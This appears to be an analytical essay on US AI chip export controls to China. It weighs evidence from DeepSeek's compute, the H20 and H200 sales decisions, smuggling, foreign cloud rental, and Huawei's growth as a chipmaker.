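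The point about copies is sound, but if distillation produced parity, a larger stock of chips would let American companies run more copies of a model without guaranteeing them a better one, as it does now. In practice, distillation falls well short of parity. According to Reuters, it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It can help a developer stay close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

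### Evidence from 2026

The unconfirmed minutes of Liang's meeting with investors contain the most direct evidence on DeepSeek's compute. Zhang writes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek believes it trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute.

These figures fit the access and performance effects well. At Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, a developer with a twentieth of the compute would be about 20 months behind. DeepSeek would then be slightly ahead of the general trend, which suggests that it is skilled but still limited by its shortage of chips. DeepSeek hopes to cut the gap to between three and six months.

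In Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in compute. But in the transcript in The Low Down, he attributes much of the gap in the later stages of training to a lack of high-quality labelled data, and says that the bottleneck is time rather than money or chips. He also says that exploratory research "needs very few" chips. Liang had a reason to stress compute when asking investors to pay for more of it, so his exceptions deserve some weight.

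According to the minutes, DeepSeek also had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it would have had fewer than 10,000 before that. This is hard to reconcile with earlier figures. ChinaTalk published an estimate of 50,000 graphics processors in 2024, and Heim and Huang cited reports of a cluster of 50,000 H800s in January 2025.

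The lower figure fits DeepSeek's known hardware better. An A100 does about a third as much computation per second as an H100, so High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s and the 2,048 H800s used for V3 are together equivalent to a little over 5,000 H-series chips. DeepSeek may also have rented chips, or the minutes may leave some out. But if the lower figure is right, V3 and R1 were more impressive than Heim and Huang thought, and their suggestion that DeepSeek needed a huge stock of chips to become efficient is less convincing.

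Evidence from Anthropic, which favours the controls, is more awkward for their supporters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

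V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so 10^26 is roughly 35 times as much. At V3's pace, 20,000 H800s could do it in six or seven months if they did nothing else, so DeepSeek could just manage a run of that size. That may not be enough for the very best models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that these figures undermined proposals to monitor large clusters, and a commenter pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models and that the largest may have used more. Liang reportedly put today's largest models at about 800 billion active parameters, more than twenty times V3's number, and said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

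Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One reason, which Heim gave in 2024, is that breakthroughs in efficiency often come from large-scale experiments, so a laboratory with few chips also tends to find fewer new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute leads to better algorithms. In this model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, even though better algorithms account for much of that growth. The model assumes the link between compute and algorithms, and DeepSeek's record is some evidence against a very tight link.

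Anthropic's interests also affect how much weight Kaplan's remarks deserve. In an essay on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic describes compute as "the most important ingredient" in frontier models and credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in it. Kaplan's admission that algorithms have contributed more to recent progress is more persuasive than his remark about the importance of compute, because only the latter matches the company's policy position.

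## Whether the controls bind, and what they are for

If better methods multiply the value of every chip, the country with more chips stays ahead. That helps the United States only if export controls leave China with fewer chips, and it justifies the controls only if the benefits of the lead outweigh the controls' drawbacks. In January 2025, people argued about both conditions at once by asking whether the controls had "failed".

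### The argument from delay

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, so the success of V3 and R1 can't show that the rules in force after that date failed. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim make this argument most fully in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They write that the US Commerce Department realised its mistake about a month after the October 2022 rules but took nearly a year to correct it. If it had moved faster, DeepSeek would have needed the H20, whose computational performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

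A faster correction would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but probably wouldn't have prevented it. Based on raw speed alone, V3's 57-day run on 2,048 chips would have taken a little over a year on the same number of H20s, or 57 days on about 13,700 of them. Chinese buyers acquired hundreds of thousands of H20s in 2024.

Heim had already explained on ChinaTalk why he expected the controls to take time. The leading systems of 2024 used around 20,000 chips, and a determined Chinese company could still get that many. He thought the controls would matter more once systems needed far more chips, perhaps millions. In *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest essay for ChinaTalk, Somala wrote that controls usually take one to two years to have an effect. He expected the lag to be longer for inference, because old chips can still run models after they are too slow to train them.

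An argument like this can explain away almost any result. A Chinese laboratory's poor results can be taken as evidence that the controls are working, while good results can be attributed to chips it bought before the rules changed. Heim did name one development that would defeat the policy, a new kind of AI whose abilities no longer depend mainly on compute. But that would show that compute had stopped mattering, not that the controls fail to restrict it.

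A dated prediction is a better test. By Somala's estimate, the revised rules of October 2023 should have had most of their effect on training within two years, by October 2025. Chinese progress in 2026 is therefore evidence about whether the controls bind, which R1 was not.

So far that evidence is mixed. Schneider estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese models were only about six months behind. DeepSeek's estimate of its lag, in the leaked minutes, was two or three times as long. Supporters of the controls can reply that the gap would have closed sooner without them. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, said people should ask where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. Schneider agreed. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe it, so the next best evidence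 is how many chips China gets.

### How chips get through

The H20 was the biggest legal gap in the controls. It is poor at raw computation, but it moves data to and from memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.4 for the H100. Somala says it produces 20% more tokens per second at its peak. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites the Chinese magazine *Caijing*'s estimate that China added 700,000 H20s in 2024, along with 300,000 Huawei chips.

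Smuggling is harder to measure. In December 2025 a US attorney in Texas announced an investigation had intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3 but very few compared with a million. The leaked minutes suggest that DeepSeek has used a route like this. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The phrase doesn't show how many it acquired or how. Huawei had reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors, and Liang said he bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

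Other leaks have helped Huawei make chips. Lin and Heim report that TSMC violated the rules by producing at least hundreds of thousands of dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei. News of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory came out in July 2024, five months before the ban itself, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile the memory.

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without smuggling. Heim used to ask job candidates how they would get around the controls if they were China, and surprisingly few mentioned cloud computing. ByteDance has built large clusters in Malaysia, and Schneider guessed that training there was only "10%-annoying" compared with training at home. A count of the chips inside China excludes the chips that Chinese companies use through foreign cloud services. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap.

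Even with all these leaks, China has far fewer chips than the US. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD: H20 Drama*, from August 2025, Heim compared an official US estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year with about 10 million on the American side. Somala had cited a Huawei plan for 400,000, which would still be 4% of the American figure.

### A surplus during a shortage

Some of the evidence most awkward for supporters of the controls came out on Schneider's own show. Besides the low rental prices for graphics processors in China, Chris Miller pointed out that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu weren't increasing their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. He suggested that they doubted the demand, or feared trouble if a chatbot said the wrong thing about Xi Jinping. A few weeks later, Schneider told Kevin Xu that China had a "weird chip surplus", with local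 governments holding unused chips.

ChinaTalk's article on the surplus gives two explanations. The first is that companies and local governments rushed to buy chips in 2023, often without knowing how to run them. Some supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were spread over several sites, with a few hundred or a few thousand at each, so nobody could train a single large model on them. The second is that demand fell as many firms gave up on building their own models. In the first half of 2024, customers used about a third of the chip-hours that China's AI data centres offered, compared with the 40–60% of capacity typically used in a public cloud service. TechSpot reports that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s also dropped, from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

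This explains how Liang could be short of chips in a country that had too many. A laboratory needs thousands of good chips in one place, and scattered ones don't help it much. But the surplus also means that in 2024 poor planning and weak demand probably limited China's total use of AI more than the export controls did.

The surplus doesn't seem to have lasted. Technical experts at Chinese companies expected it to end by mid-2025, and demand did pick up after R1. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* reports that Tencent ordered 100,000 to 200,000 H20s.

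### Military advantage or economic growth

The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses. In his January 2025 interview with Miles Brundage, Schneider called this "somewhat disingenuous". He said the military would get compute first, but that AI also adds to "national productive capacity", and that differences in economic growth had done much to settle the Cold War. He argued that the United States should therefore want the equivalent of a hundred mathematicians like John von Neumann, not just five.

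Schneider later guessed, in his conversation with Chhabra, that between 0.5% and 2% of the chips went directly to uses such as modelling nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has a million chips, its army uses 1%, or 10,000, and export controls then cut the total to 100,000. If the army gets first pick, as he expects, it keeps all 10,000 and civilian users bear the entire loss. The controls weaken the army only if it comes to need far more chips, or if slower civilian research leaves it with worse technology.

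Schneider's military argument is about what AI may be able to do in the future. Talking to Xu on ChinaTalk, he imagined AI doing the work of a thousand von Neumanns on problems such as underwater radar and laser weapons, which could bring "a dramatic military advantage". He said AI couldn't do this yet, but that it was reasonable to see a "double-digit possibility" that it soon would. He said anyone who accepts that premise has to take export controls very seriously. He also admitted that restricting who can work on AI would have "global social costs", and found it sad that politics spoiled what would otherwise be good news about a cheaper technology.

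Even a 10% chance of a decisive military advantage could justify major sacrifices, provided the controls would affect who gets it. But the case for the controls then depends on a forecast. Heim accepted this in August 2025, saying that if AI turns out not to be decisive in the next four or five years, selling chips now does little harm, because much better ones will have replaced them by then.

The economic rationale doesn't depend on such a forecast, and it is a more honest description of what the controls do. It is also much harder to defend to anyone outside the United States, because it makes slower Chinese growth the point of the policy. Under the military rationale, harm such as slower medical research in China is a regrettable side effect. Miller resisted this on ChinaTalk, saying that the United States hadn't been trying to make China poorer. Brundage agreed that the official rationale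 was somewhat disingenuous, but he wanted a policy that still let China grow and put AI to good use. Such a policy would require more precise controls than the Commerce Department had the staff to run.

Xu thought that critics were confusing tactics with strategy. Export controls are a tactic, and he judged that they had worked reasonably well, because Chinese laboratories would have gone much further without them. The strategic question is whether the United States should be holding China back at all. Brundage distinguished imperfect policies from counterproductive ones. DeepSeek's success showed that the controls hadn't completely stopped Chinese progress, but they could still be worth keeping.

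Both distinctions are useful, but applying Brundage's requires first answering Xu's question about strategy. If the controls push China to build its own strong chip industry, a government worried about the next three years might call them imperfect, while one worried about the next twenty might call them counterproductive.

### Counting chips instead of months

In July 2026 Schneider restated his position on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, hosted by Sebastian Mallaby. He said that since ChatGPT came out, the lag between the best Chinese and American models had gone from 18 months to nine, back up to 12, and then down to about six. He argued that this lag matters less in the long run than total compute, because people can copy algorithms and data. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world had 10 or 12 times as much compute as China. Later in the episode, according to a machine-generated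 transcript, he put the ratio at 10 to 13 and said he expected it to hold for five years because anyone can count the factories and the tools.

A six-month lag is compatible with a compute gap that large, because at the fastest estimated rate of catch-up, a tenfold compute disadvantage corresponds to a lag of only about seven months.

Mallaby objected that foreign companies can run a good open Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, on American clouds. China's lack of chips would not affect those users, and the American laboratories would lose revenue. Schneider conceded that this seriously threatened the laboratories' business. But he pointed out that serving a model to many people takes much more compute than training it, and that China has few chips to spare for foreign customers. He also doubted that China would gain much influence by giving models away, since users can easily switch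 to another.

His reply works if the aim is national productive capacity. A German company that runs Kimi K3 on an American cloud pays rent to an American company, and the productivity gain goes to Germany. The reply works less well if the aim is security. Schneider argued that even with equally good models, Chinese state hackers would have "probably two orders of magnitude" fewer chips to run them on, but his own count supports only one. Mallaby also raised biological weapons, for which an attacker might need only a few copies of a capable model, and Schneider said he had no good answer.

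Schneider's shift away from the lag between models is convenient for a supporter of export controls, since that lag is shrinking, but it is principled in the sense that he didn't invent the new yardstick for the occasion. In December 2024 he was already talking about the compute that countries would need for inference, and a month later he was talking about the hundred von Neumanns.

Schneider doesn't apply it consistently, though. Later in the podcast, discussing US policy, he said that a lead in model quality is "still really useful" because it lets Americans find and fix software flaws before Chinese models can exploit them. That argument depends on the lag he had played down. Also, the ratio measures what the controls restrict rather than what they are meant to achieve. Chips and output don't always move together. Much of China's compute sat idle in 2024, and China could get more economic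 benefit from each chip while the ratio stayed at 10 to 1. His case would be stronger if he also tracked how much AI each country uses.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in write-downs, according to Buntz (2025), in *Nvidia resumes China AI chip sales amid U.S. policy reversal*. In July the administration promised to license the sales again. By August it was granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue, though Trump had first asked for 20%.

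Schneider's main complaint at the time was that Trump had got so little in exchange. He said the president could have asked China to stop harassing the Philippines, or spent the money on drones for Taiwan or on catching smugglers. In January he had worried that Trump would trade the controls away for soybean purchases. By August he seemed willing to trade them himself if he got enough in return, a more flexible position than his remarks to Xu suggest.

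In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD: Trump to Sell H200s to China*, Schneider's guest, Dmitri Alperovitch, said "it's a disaster". Schneider's own objection was largely economic. He said the United States should be "consolidating the technology that drives productivity, not ceding it to a rival", and cited an Institute for Progress chart that gave the United States and its allies a 13-to-1 lead in compute. He said it was unclear who would lead in five to 15 years if the sales went ahead. He joked that China's security ministry might stop the sales by deciding that the chips were a CIA plot, but called this a long shot.

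Something close to the unlikely outcome happened. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). American reluctance doesn't explain this, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But China's government was issuing its own import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, and most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

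On 17 November, days after Jensen Huang stepped down, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, or about 80,000 chips at the same assumed $30,000 each. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. So at the start of December 2026 the United States had approved sales that Nvidia was no longer making, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the future of the licensing agreement as in doubt.

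### The case for selling

Huang had argued for years that the United States should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called giving it up "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At the pace of its last quarter of sales, Nvidia would earn nearly $10 billion a year from China, and its own projection in 2025 was reportedly $15 billion. Schneider had countered in August 2025 that a $4 trillion company would be fine without that revenue.

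The more serious argument is that every sale Nvidia loses gives Huawei a customer. Those customers fund Huawei's next chip, and their engineers fix its software. Heim conceded the point was fair, and Miller noted that the controls might give Tencent and Alibaba the same interest as Huawei and the Chinese state. Liang, for example, reportedly bought Huawei chips to strengthen the domestic industry even though he could get others. According to James, Chinese chips dominated the home market by August 2026.

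Supporters of the controls answer that China would have built up Huawei anyway. Chhabra says China became determined to do so when the first Trump administration acted against ZTE and Huawei, before the chip controls existed. Heim adds that demand for smartphones pushes China's chipmakers to advance whether or not anyone buys their AI chips. In 2026, China's government limited imports of a better American chip when China had the chance to buy it, which supports their view.

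But past controls may be part of the reason for that caution. Schneider said in December 2025 that Chinese companies were unlikely to bet their future on Nvidia while American policy was so changeable. If he is right, the controls did help Huawei, and lifting them now wouldn't undo that, because Chinese buyers would still expect another ban.

How much this matters depends on how fast Huawei grows. Starting from 200,000 chips in 2025, it would have to double its output every year for more than five years to reach the 10 million that Heim gave for the American side, and each of its chips would probably still be weaker than an American one. American output will grow too. On these figures, Huawei is unlikely to close the gap this decade, but the controls may have brought forward the date when it does.
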